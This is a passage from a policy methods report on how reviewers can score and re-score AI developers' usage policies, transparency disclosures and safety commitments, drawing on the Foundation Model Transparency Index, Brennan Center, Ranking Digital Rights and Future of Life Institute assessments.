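This seems right for misuse because, as the government's text pointed out, the developer of an open model can still try to enforce its licence. It is harder to justify for the security of weights that a company intends to give away, though even those need protection until release. A workable rule is to excuse a company that doesn't offer the kind of product in question, and to score one that offers it in a form that makes the safeguard difficult.

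### Different duties need different evidence

Few recommendations are as simple as "prohibit this use". In July 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington civil-liberties group, published 22 recommendations on protecting elections from the misuse of generative AI. *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024) groups them under usage policies, product interventions, enforcement and transparency. Each category requires a different kind of evidence.

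Harper wanted companies to ban political advertisers from using their generative AI advertising tools. To check for a ban, a reviewer needs the dated text of the policy and the definitions behind it. Those definitions can determine whether a policy meets the recommendation, because Meta counted advertisements on some social issues as political while Google counted only election advertisements. But the text proves only that the ban exists. An advertiser can evade it by not declaring an advertisement as political, so Harper thought a fully effective ban also needed automated detection, which would be a second indicator.

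The policy text is nearly useless for checking whether a developer has adopted a product feature. Harper, for example, recommended that chatbots disclose how old their training data is when they answer time-sensitive questions about an election. To score this, a reviewer would have to ask the chatbot a fixed set of such questions and save the answers with the date. One good answer isn't enough, since the same chatbot may respond differently in its mobile app or in Spanish.

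Recommendations about enforcement are harder to score. Harper asked companies to enforce their election rules all year round, to staff the responsible teams adequately, and to impose escalating restrictions on people who repeatedly break the rules. A clause that allows a developer to suspend accounts shows only that it has the power to do so. Evidence that it uses this power would come from figures on suspensions, including figures for months without a major election, or from internal records that outsiders seldom see. If neither is available, the accurate score is "unknown". Some enforcement recommendations may not be worth scoring from outside. For example, Harper asked for channels that alert a company's leadership to new problems, but these are entirely internal, and Harper didn't explain what would satisfy the request.

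A transparency recommendation asks the company to publish information, so if a careful search finds no report, the company has not complied. Harper asked for regular reports, at least quarterly in major election years, with the number of requests that violated the rules, the error rates of the company's classifiers and the composition of the teams responsible. In the other three cases, missing public evidence is a gap in what the reviewer knows, not a failure by the company. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero for weight security may protect its weights well without saying so publicly.

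The heading above a recommendation can mislead a reviewer about where to find the evidence. Two of the six items that Harper lists under usage policies concern the developer's own conduct: not personalizing answers to political questions, and not releasing tools that clone real people's voices. A usage policy governs what users do, so a reviewer would need to look elsewhere for evidence on these two items.

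### A worked example

The Center for American Progress recommended in February 2024 that people be able to report violations to the developer, whichever product they were using. Harper made much the same recommendation five months later, asking for a reporting option inside the chat and a way to report apps that break the developer's terms. Scoring this as a single yes-or-no question would lead to disputes, so the table divides it into five questions.

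| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Can users of the developer's own chatbot report a violation from within the conversation? | Dated screen recording from an ordinary account, in which the user can state what is wrong | A thumbs-down button and nothing more |
| Can users of another company's product report to the developer without having an account with it? | A public form that asks which product is concerned, and an acknowledged test report | A general customer-support address |
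| Must deployers offer this route inside their products? | A binding clause in the contract or in a policy that the contract incorporates | A guide that says deployers "should" |
| Must deployers pass on reports of violations that they receive themselves? | A binding clause that specifies which reports, and how soon | A duty to cooperate if the developer asks |
| Does the developer publish what became of the reports? | Numbers received and acted on in a stated period, with third-party products shown separately | A promise to read every report |

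The right-hand column is as useful as the middle one. In January 2024, according to the Center for American Progress, ChatGPT users could only mark an answer as good or bad. By July, Harper listed ChatGPT among the chatbots that already had a reporting option. OpenAI may have improved the function, or Harper may have applied a looser standard. Readers could tell which if both reviewers had written down whether a thumbs-down counts as a reporting option.

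Two of the exclusions follow Mushkani's rules in *Measuring What Matters* for a 2026 index of how far the public can influence AI developers. Mushkani gives no credit for a complaints channel that users cannot distinguish from ordinary customer support, or for a feedback channel with no record of what happened to the feedback.

The five questions leave out part of the original recommendation. The Center for American Progress also wanted developers to employ enough people to read the reports. An outsider cannot check this, and the fifth question covers the closest thing that can be checked from public evidence. The questions also leave out appeals, because appeals mainly protect the person whose account the developer has restricted and so need their own indicators.

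OpenAI would probably have passed the first two questions and failed the other three, based on the facts the Center for American Progress reported in September 2024. The company had both reporting routes, but no known rule requiring deployers to display them or pass on complaints, and no general count of reports. "Two out of five" is more informative than "had not made the changes", and OpenAI would know exactly which clauses were missing. How much improvement should count as adoption is a separate decision.

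### Half points and weights

Yes-or-no scores are crude because a company that barely meets a criterion gets the same point as one that far exceeds it. Wang and colleagues gave Cohere the point for external red-teaming because it took part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. OpenAI received the same point for a standing network of outside experts. Salesforce had run two external exercises of its own but received no point because it had not published enough for Wang and colleagues to judge them.

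Graded scores can give credit for partial adoption, but the middle score can be ambiguous. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave two points if a company met a practice, one if it "maybe" met it and none if it failed, for a maximum of 84. Scores ranged from 48 percent for Meta to 82 percent for Anthropic. But a "maybe" could mean that the company did half of what the government recommended, that the policy was unclear, or that the scorer was unsure. The total therefore cannot distinguish a company that partly follows every practice from one whose policy is poorly written. A finer scale doesn't fix a vague criterion either. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers themselves suspected was too broad.

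A half point is useful when it has a fixed meaning. On accessibility for disabled users, Mushkani gives half a point for a company's own claim if it states the date and the products covered, and a full point if someone independent has verified it. Two yes-or-no questions, one about the claim and one about the verification, would give the same total and let the reader see which half was missing. Grades are useful mainly when the recommendation concerns an amount, such as how many days a developer keeps data or how many languages its reporting form supports. Otherwise, more questions are better than more grades, and each yes-or-no question has only one boundary for scorers to disagree about.

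Neither system deals with missing evidence by itself, so Mushkani calculates the score three times, counting unknown answers as zeros, leaving them out, and counting them as full points. For example, Wang and colleagues found evidence for one of Google's three weight-security indicators and no clear information on the other two, so Google scores 33 percent on the first calculation and 100 percent on the second and third. The second calculation is the most misleading, because companies rarely publish a statement that they don't do something, and a score based only on known answers will therefore consist almost entirely of successes. Mushkani sensibly also publishes the share of questions with known answers, which was about 40 percent for OpenAI, the best-documented company in the pilot.

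Scores also depend on how the indicators are weighted. Wang and colleagues count all 30 equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outside reports have two, so public reporting determines 23 percent of a company's score and rewards determine 7 percent. Reporting has more indicators because the White House text lists more details for it, not because anyone decided it was three and a half times as important. If the eight commitments count equally instead, the average score falls to 49 percent and Microsoft overtakes Google.

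Unequal weights would let a reviewer give more weight to the criteria tied to the most harm, but the reviewer then has to justify each weight, and a company that dislikes its result will attack the weights first. Equal weights are easier to defend and recalculate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues put their spreadsheet online so that readers could enter different scores and see how the totals change. Mushkani tests the ranking by leaving out one group of indicators at a time, and recommends that public buyers set a minimum score for each group as well as for the total.

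A minimum of this kind suits the worked example better than any set of weights. OpenAI scores two points out of five, or 40 percent, but a teenager who receives a harmful answer from Snapchat's My AI is unlikely to look for a form on OpenAI's website, since OpenAI's name may not appear in the app. For that user, the third question matters more than the other four together. A reviewer could weight the questions equally and still not count the recommendation as met until the developer requires deployers to put the reporting route in their products.

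## Should reviewers rely on public documents or also ask the companies?

Reviewers do best to ask the companies but give credit only for what is public. Some reviewers read only what the companies have published. Others send the companies a questionnaire or draft scores, and some simply accept what the companies say about themselves. Each method produces its own errors, which can be larger than the changes a re-review is meant to detect.

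The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Stanford-led scorecard behind the early figures on enforcement, has changed its method twice. Companies earn one point for each of 100 indicators on which they disclose enough about their flagship *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that others can build products on. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

### What a search of public documents misses

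For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues searched the web for information about ten companies, then let each company contest its draft scores. Searching the web treats every company alike and needs nobody's permission. But the researchers acknowledged in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) that they may have missed information scattered across the web, and that some of what they found answered an indicator only indirectly.

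Even a careful search of public documents can miss relevant information. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had to document six companies that had not submitted reports. They searched by hand and, in parallel, ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent could make up to ten searches per indicator on the company's own pages and read the PDF files it found. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on an average of 8.

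Most of the agent's extra finds, almost nine per company, came from the part of the index that includes usage policies and safety tooling. The researchers did better on training data and computing power, where the answers are usually deep in a few long documents. A reviewer who looks for usage rules by hand will therefore probably miss some, although not every find would have changed a score.

Wan and colleagues still checked everything the agent returned, and no published score came from an AI system. The researchers mostly erred by overlooking things, but the agent also returned passages that only looked relevant, and often only an expert could tell. Anthropic was one of the six companies, which is reason enough not to let a tool built on Claude decide the scores. Newer models probably miss less than Claude 4 did, but a company that loses a point because of a missed page can send the reviewer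 the link. It has no reason to report an irrelevant passage that gained it a point.

A review of public documents misses whatever a company hasn't published. Wang and colleagues gave most companies a zero for the security of model weights, but in the 2025 index 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some in response to the index. The two studies cover different companies and apply different criteria, but at least some of the earlier zeros were probably due to missing information.

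### What happens when companies fill in the form

For the 2024 edition, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 developers to report on themselves, and 14 did. These developers discussed their draft scores with the researchers by email and video call for several weeks. Each developer disclosed information that had not been public before, on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the index published it.

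The public learned more this way, but most of the 21-point rise in the average score over about six months probably came from the new method. Assuming every new disclosure earned a point, information that was already public accounted for about 41 points, only four more than in 2023. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points with the same model as the year before. Some of the new answers were easy to give, such as several companies' statements that they used no human labor to create training data.

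When the researchers discussed draft scores with companies in 2025, the companies corrected or expanded their answers on about 19 indicators each. This raised the average score by nearly 10 points, or about a quarter of the final figure. Some of the increase must have come from correcting the researchers' mistakes, but some of it rewarded companies for having staff with time to reply. IBM, which scored a record 95 points, wrote almost every answer in the format of the examples the researchers supplied.

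Companies can also refuse to take part. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit companies selling to businesses, and another that its team was too busy. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025, so it received no score. A company that expects a bad result would prefer no score to a low one, so the researchers were right to write reports for six important companies that had not submitted one.

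### Why 37, 58 and 41 are not a trend

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Researchers' search | Companies' reports | 7 companies' reports, 6 by the researchers |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) announced the 2025 result and mentions the change in criteria, though its title does not. Besides the companies' conduct, the indicators and the set of companies had also changed. Several indicators were deliberately made stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The four companies new to the index all scored in the bottom half. The source of the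 evidence mattered too, since the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25.

Part of that gap comes from differences between the companies rather than from the method. On six indicators where the evidence had to be public, such as whether the company had released the model's weights, the companies that wrote reports still scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5. That difference is proportionally much smaller than the overall gap, so writing a report probably adds many points by itself.

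The fairest comparison uses only the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025, which keeps the companies and the source of evidence the same. Their average, calculated from the published scores, fell 2 points, from 56 to 54, compared with 17 points overall. The stricter indicators could easily account for a 2-point fall.

This small change combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta lost 29. The two gains are impressive because the test had become harder. Meta's loss is harder to interpret because it reflects both the harder test and whatever Meta stopped disclosing. The paper also gives Meta both 28 and 31 points for 2025, and Anthropic both 43 and 46. Only the higher figures produce the published average of 40.69.

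The best evidence of a decline is that companies stopped disclosing specific facts they used to disclose, because a change of indicators can't explain their absence. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but named no provider in 2025. Meta had disclosed the number and type of chips it used, but in 2025 it disclosed only the type and the total hours. It had also published the categories of behavior it restricted for Llama 2, but not for Llama 4. In each case the company was reporting on a newer model, and its disclosures about the older one are still public.

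Wan and colleagues compare how enforcement is described in two of OpenAI's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models. The GPT-4 card described automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. In the o3 card, they found little more than a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if the prompt may violate OpenAI's policies. This is weaker evidence than the other examples because OpenAI has also described enforcement elsewhere, including in its January 2024 usage policy. A less detailed system card therefore does not prove that OpenAI explained less overall.

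### Usage policies and safety tooling in the 2025 index

The index has five indicators on usage policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the rules, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ by region. Another five cover the safeguards, or *mitigations*, around a deployed model. Five of the six developers in the Center for American Progress review received scores.

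| Developer | Usage policy (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 5 |
| Google | 4 | 5 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft | Declined | Declined |
| Average of all 13 companies | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The average score for usage policies, 69 percent, is high partly because all 13 companies earned the points for stating who may use the model and for what. On the three remaining indicators, which include both of those on enforcement, they earned 19 of a possible 39 points. Meta earned none of the three and Anthropic earned all of them, so Anthropic had published at least some statistics on enforcement. The 2025 edition dropped the indicators on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and allows appeals, so its results can't be used to update the 2023 finding that only 2 of 10 developers gave users a justification.

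The high scores for mitigations are weak evidence of what deployers must do. One indicator gives a point for "built-in or recommended" protection for outside developers against adversarial attacks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An optional filter earns the same point as a compulsory one. The Center for American Progress had complained that deployers could leave the filters off, so a developer could earn all five points without adopting the Center's recommendation.

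### Taking companies at their word

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including all six in the Center for American Progress review, signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. Their eight commitments on deceptive AI-generated election content included detecting it, responding to it and being open about their policies. A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, assessed how well the companies had kept these commitments.

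The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates on the accord's website in September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85 percent gave Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 replied to the Center. The Center rated each commitment on each occasion as met, partially met, or not met, exempting companies from commitments that did not fit their products, and kept each company's best rating from the three occasions.

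The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, as its label "commitment met per self-report" makes clear. The rating therefore depended heavily on how much a company wrote. Google received the top rating for public education when it told Warner about election information panels and €25 million for media literacy programs, but only the middle rating for its statement on the accord's website, which mentioned its support for media literacy in general terms. Using the better of a company's two answers is fair to a company that was brief in one of them. But a company that has done little can still get a good rating by describing it at length.

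None of the lowest ratings, "not met", rests on evidence that a company broke a commitment. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix on the method, attributes 65.5 percent of them to missing reports and the other 34.5 percent to reports that skipped a commitment. Anthropic, for example, received a "not met" because its reply to Warner covered seven commitments but left out public education. Silence may count as a failure under the commitment to transparency, but "unknown" would have been more accurate for the other seven.

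The Brennan Center (2025) also published its correspondence, which few reviewers do, and the emails show that the number of replies means little. The 12 include Amazon, Google and ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software. The Center wrote on December 18, in at least two cases to a general press address, and asked for answers by "Monday, January 16th", although that date was a Thursday. Amazon answered 12 days late with a statement on responsible AI that never mentions elections. Google referred the Center to its existing website update on the accord. ElevenLabs replied the same day with a link.

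The accord set no standard for what companies should report, and the Center recommended that any future accord include reporting requirements and independent audits. In its *Open Letter re AI Elections* (June 2026), Verified Voting was still asking companies for periodic transparency reports and a commitment to the accord in future elections.

### Counting only what is public

Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology companies on privacy and free expression since 2015, is stricter about evidence and considers only what a company publicly discloses. It excludes unpublished policies and journalists' accounts. Companies earn full, partial or no credit on each question. If reviewers find nothing relevant, the company receives "no disclosure found", which leaves open what it does in private.

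Companies can comment on the method, as they did before the 2017 edition, along with academics, investors and civil-society groups. But under the rule on evidence, a company cannot earn credit by describing an unpublished practice in an email to the researchers. It has to publish the practice first, which lets everyone read about it.

In October 2023, Ranking Digital Rights circulated draft indicators for consumer products built on generative AI in its *Call for Feedback* (2023). The Center for American Progress recommended much of the same four months later. The indicators cover whether a company discloses what it forbids, every method it uses to block content or restrict accounts, how often it used each method, and which rules users had broken. Under the draft, users should be able to report problematic behavior by the model and learn the outcome. They should also be able to appeal account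 restrictions, and the company should publish how many appeals it receives and what share it grants. The group dropped a similar indicator on appeals against blocked content because a wrongly suspended account does more harm than one wrongly refused prompt.

Deployers face extra questions, such as whether they explain the developer's rules and how those rules fit with their own. Ranking Digital Rights wanted the deployer to act for the user in any complaint that involves the developer, while the Center for American Progress wanted users to have a direct route to the developer. A direct route is safer when the deployer itself has broken the rules, but a user who only wants a bad answer fixed would probably prefer to deal with one company.

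The group's 2025 index did not use these draft indicators, so it provides little information about generative AI policies. It scored 14 companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies. Microsoft came first with 50 percent, followed by Alphabet with 49 and Meta with 47, according to Altiorem's summary, *Ranking digital rights*. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) reported that two companies had stopped publishing data on how they enforce their advertising policies.

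As a re-review, though, the index is a better model than the Stanford one. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025), the researchers kept the 2022 indicators, compared only questions they had asked in both years, and corrected a few old scores where they had since refined the criteria. Ten of 13 companies improved, and most of those with published figures gained only a point or so, while X fell by 14.6 points. X's fall is therefore much easier to interpret than Meta's 29-point fall in the Stanford index. The cut-off date still mattered, because X published a transparency report in September 2024, a month too late to count, and that report is mentioned only in the footnotes.

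A small organization can combine these methods cheaply. It should save copies of the policies before it contacts anyone, because a company may edit a page once it knows what the reviewer is looking for. It can then send each company its draft scores and mark which facts were already public, which the company published in reply, and which are supported only by what the company told the reviewer. The Center for American Progress reported no such exchange in 2024. It confused content filtering with abuse monitoring on Azure, a mistake Microsoft could probably have corrected by email.

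### The reviewers' own interests

Asking companies for information also brings reviewers closer to them. Wan and colleagues write that repeated contact with company staff increased trust. This is useful, but it makes the reviewers' independence more important.

Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the index came out. The paper discloses this on its first page and states that the team had finalized all scores before he started, that he took no part afterwards, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. This was a reasonable way to handle the conflict, and nothing suggests that it affected Google's score of 41, which is almost exactly the average. But the disclosure omits when he and Google began discussing the job, and Bommasani is also a lead author. A stricter rule would bar anyone from scoring a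 company while discussing a job there, and would require an outsider to rescore that company.

The two men also worked together on the White House commitments study, and Klyman wrote the 2024 study of usage policies. A small group has therefore produced much of the evidence in this field, and a blind spot they share could affect all of it.

The Stanford center that houses the index also has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM received the highest score in the index's history, 95. The paper states that these ties did not affect the results, and readers can judge the scores for themselves because the project publishes each company's answers next to them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, prints OpenAI's general description of where its training data came from beside the zero it received. Readers can check IBM's hundred answers in the same way.

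## When does a policy change count as adopting a recommendation?

A developer has adopted a recommendation if its policies meet the recommendation now but did not before the reviewer published it. To show this, a reviewer needs dated copies of both versions and has to assess each using the same questions. The change counts as adoption even if the developer made it for a reason unrelated to the review.

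### From baseline to published verdict

Before publishing anything or contacting the companies, the reviewer saves a copy of every relevant page, with its web address, the date of saving and any effective date on the page. Having a public archive save the pages too helps protect the reviewer from suspicion of altering the text.

The reviewer also freezes the indicators and the rule for partly meeting one. Better indicators often emerge later, and the reviewer can add them, but has to either score the old copies on them too or report those results separately. The Center for American Progress could properly have added documentation for deployers to its priorities in September 2024 if it had first scored the January pages on it.

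At the re-review, the reviewer saves the same pages again, looks for new ones, and runs each pair of versions through a program that marks every added and deleted word. Most of the changes will be trivial, but changing "should" to "must" turns advice into a duty, and a new definition can change the meaning of a rule whose wording stays the same. If a rule has disappeared, the reviewer should look for it in the developer's other documents before recording it as withdrawn.

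Each indicator then gets one verdict, preferably from two people working separately. The reviewer publishes the verdict beside the old and new passages, with links to the saved copies. If no passage was found, the reviewer should list the pages searched and the dates.

### Archives and what they miss

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves web pages at irregular intervals, and anyone can ask it to save a page immediately. Other archives track terms and policies more systematically. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection recorded 141 documents from 48 generative AI services twice a day from September 26, 2023 to December 1, 2025, a period that includes both of the think tank's readings. It began as a project of the law school clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, and volunteers later took it over. Someone checking whether a usage policy changed between January and August 2024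 could start with this collection, if it includes that policy and was already tracking it in January.

For later changes, ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and rates the importance of each change it detects. The ratings are only a rough guide, since a new date on the privacy policy of Cursor, a coding tool, is rated "medium", the same as a restructured usage policy from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of policies on the most severe risks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with fields for when each company published and last updated its policy.

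All of these services work from a list of known documents, so they can miss an important rule that appears elsewhere. In January 2024, the Center for American Progress learned about Anthropic's new reporting button from a help-center article. The button was the change closest to what the think tank wanted, but an archive of legal terms would have missed it. Archives also can't capture custom contracts or settings that appear only after a deployer logs in. To document such a setting, the reviewer needs an account and dated screenshots.

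Developers also move rules from one document to another, or write a second document on the same subject. Anthropic wrote a second document shortly before a California law, SB 53, began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company already had a detailed framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. The new framework was much thinner and attached no binding safeguards to its levels of risk, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A reviewer who tracked only the older policy would record Anthropic's promises but miss the document with legal force.

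Some changes never appear in a document. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked which of more than 400 social issues OpenAI's and DeepSeek's systems refused to discuss, and found evidence that its method can detect unannounced policy changes. A reviewer can use a shift in refusals as a cue to look again, but it doesn't prove that anyone rewrote a rule, since a new model version may simply behave differently.

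### Seven verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Already in place | The baseline copy meets the indicator | Azure's compulsory content filter |
| Adopted in full | The later copy meets all of it and the baseline copy did not | A new clause requires deployers to show a link for reports to the developer |
| Adopted in part | A change after the baseline meets a part that the reviewer can name | OpenAI's May 2024 report on one kind of violation |
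| Met by other means | A different measure protects the same people equally well | An app store requires the link, so the developer's contract doesn't have to |
| Adopted then withdrawn | A version after the baseline met the indicator, but the latest does not | A developer publishes two quarterly reports and then stops |
| Not found | A documented search turned up no evidence | No public rule about passing on complaints |
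| Not applicable | The company has no product of the relevant kind | Image labels, for a developer of text-only models |

"Met by other means" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because a company can argue that almost anything is equivalent. The verdict should apply only if the substitute protects the same people. Google's reporting rule for Android apps is a partial substitute at best, since it didn't necessarily help people who used the same product on a website.

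A recommendation marked "not found" may still have been adopted. The developer may impose the duty in a contract, follow the practice without writing it down, or have published it on a page that the reviewer overlooked. So "we found no developer that requires this" is safer than "no developer requires this". The reviewer can treat a careful search that finds nothing as a failure by the developer only when the recommendation is to publish something.

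### The adoption rate

The verdicts can be reduced to one figure:

adoption rate = newly met indicators / applicable indicators not met at baseline

Suppose a review has 20 indicators. Two don't apply to a particular developer, and it already meets six, which leaves 12 to adopt. If it later meets three of those 12, its adoption rate is 25 percent. It then meets nine of the 18 applicable indicators, or 50 percent, but that figure measures the state of its policies rather than how much they changed.

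Developers with good policies have few recommendations left to adopt, so a single change can move their adoption rates a lot. A developer that closes its only gap scores 100 percent, while one that closes six of its 12 gaps scores 50 percent. A developer with no gaps has no rate. The reviewer should therefore publish the counts next to the percentage.

### Rescoring the September 2024 follow-up

In September 2024 the Center for American Progress reported that none of six developers had made the changes it recommended. The table gives a verdict for each developer on each of the four September priorities, using only facts from the think tank's two reports. "Not settled" means that the reports contain too little about that developer to reach a verdict.

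| Developer | End-user reporting | Safety tooling, on by default | Transparency reporting | Documentation for deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly met, unclear whether new | Not found (tools optional) | Adopted in part | Partly met |
| Anthropic | Partly in place already | Not found (tools optional) | Not found | Partly met |
| Microsoft | Partly in place already | Already in place on Azure | Not found | Not settled |
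| Amazon | Not settled | Not settled | Not found | Not settled |
| Google | Partly met, unclear whether new | Not found (tools optional) | Not found | Not settled |
| Meta | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Nine of the 24 cells are not settled. OpenAI's reporting cell is undated because its feedback form existed in January and it is unclear whether the company later made it easier to reach. Google's is undated because its rule for Android apps appears only in the September report.

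The calculation has to exclude the documentation column because the think tank hadn't recommended better documentation in February. That leaves 18 cells. Microsoft already met the tooling recommendation, so developers had something left to adopt in 17 of them. The results below count unsettled cells as unmet.

| What counts | Result |
|---|---|
| A developer that adopted the whole package | 0 of 6 developers |
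| A cell newly met in full | 0 of 17 |
| A cell newly met at least in part | 1 of 17 (6 percent) |
| The same, if the two undated steps were new | 3 of 17 (18 percent) |
| A cell met at least in part, whether or not the step was new | 6 of 18 (33 percent) |
| The same, with optional safety tools counted as a part | 11 of 18 (61 percent) |

"None made the changes" therefore holds if a developer has to adopt the whole package. For five of the six developers, the reports name at least one priority that the developer plainly hadn't met. They name none for Meta, so that verdict rests on the think tank's general statement. The claim also holds, as far as the evidence goes, if each cell is judged separately and only full adoption counts. Five of the 17 cells are unsettled, so the adoption rate could in principle be as high as 29 percent, although nothing in the reports suggests that Amazon or Meta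 had adopted anything.

If partial steps count, the statement is false, because OpenAI's May report on influence operations came after the recommendation and met a small part of it.

The last two rows credit practices that predate the review, such as Azure's compulsory filter and Anthropic's reporting button. They show how much of the package the developers had in September, and an adoption rate should leave those practices out. The jump from 33 to 61 percent comes from giving part credit for optional safety tools. All six companies offered safety tools, so a reviewer who gives that credit adds five cells. The think tank wanted the tools on by default, which is a good reason not to give it.

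A fairer headline would have been that no developer was known to have newly adopted any of the recommendations in full, that OpenAI had adopted one in part, and that Microsoft had met one before the review began. This is still a poor record for the industry.

### Withdrawal and weakening

The adoption rate counts only gains. If a developer adopts three recommendations but drops three practices it had at the baseline, its rate goes up even though its users may be no better off. The reviewer should report all dropped practices next to the rate.

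The best-documented shortfalls concern frontier safety frameworks, which set out how developers will test their most powerful models and what they will do if the tests reveal a serious danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked their compliance shortly after the February 10, 2025 deadline. It found that ten of the 16 had "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

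"Failed to fulfill every component" is ambiguous in the same way as the think tank's verdict, because it could mean that the ten companies fulfilled some components or none. But only six companies received an F, so the reviewers must have given at least four of the ten credit for something. The grades also show that formal compliance was not enough for a good mark. Even when companies had published everything they promised, the reviewers found their thresholds for dangerous capabilities vague and incomplete.

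The companies had accepted the deadline themselves, so they had no grounds to object that the review came too soon. But a verdict can go out of date. xAI had published a draft made up largely of placeholders by February 2025, and it published a fuller version in August. A reviewer should record the commitment as met six months late, since neither "not found" nor "adopted in full" would show that.

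The larger changes came afterwards. In July 2026, the public radio station WBUR reported in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The story was based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of the four had made a pause depend on what competitors did.

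The overall grades barely reflect these losses. Compared with the previous edition, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, Meta rose from D to D+, and only OpenAI fell, from C+ to C. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow each company over time. That is good practice, but a grade that averages dozens of indicators can rise even when a company drops its most important promise. The experts also chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't work out how much the pause pledges counted. The institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change, but its key recommendations for OpenAI and Meta don't mention it.

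The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. This is a reasonable argument for marking some safeguards "not applicable", but it doesn't excuse Mistral from the institute's first recommendation, to publish a safety framework, which a company can do whether or not it releases its weights.

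The finding about Anthropic, at least, is easy to confirm. Under its earlier policy, the company would have to pause if a model reached certain capabilities and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and people at Anthropic explained the decision publicly. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities in question, though he did not think Anthropic had misjudged its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

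Karnofsky's point is serious, because a rule that gives a company a reason to misread its own tests could be worse than a softer rule. But it explains the withdrawal without changing the verdict, which is still "withdrawn". A reviewer can print the company's explanation next to the verdict.

A weakened commitment is harder to spot when it keeps the same key word. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind also expressed support for a pause. But the pause they supported would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all agreed to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals also left open what would trigger a pause and who would decide. A search for "pause" would find it in both the old and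 new statements, so the reviewer has to compare the conditions and count a promise with a new condition as weaker than the same promise without it.

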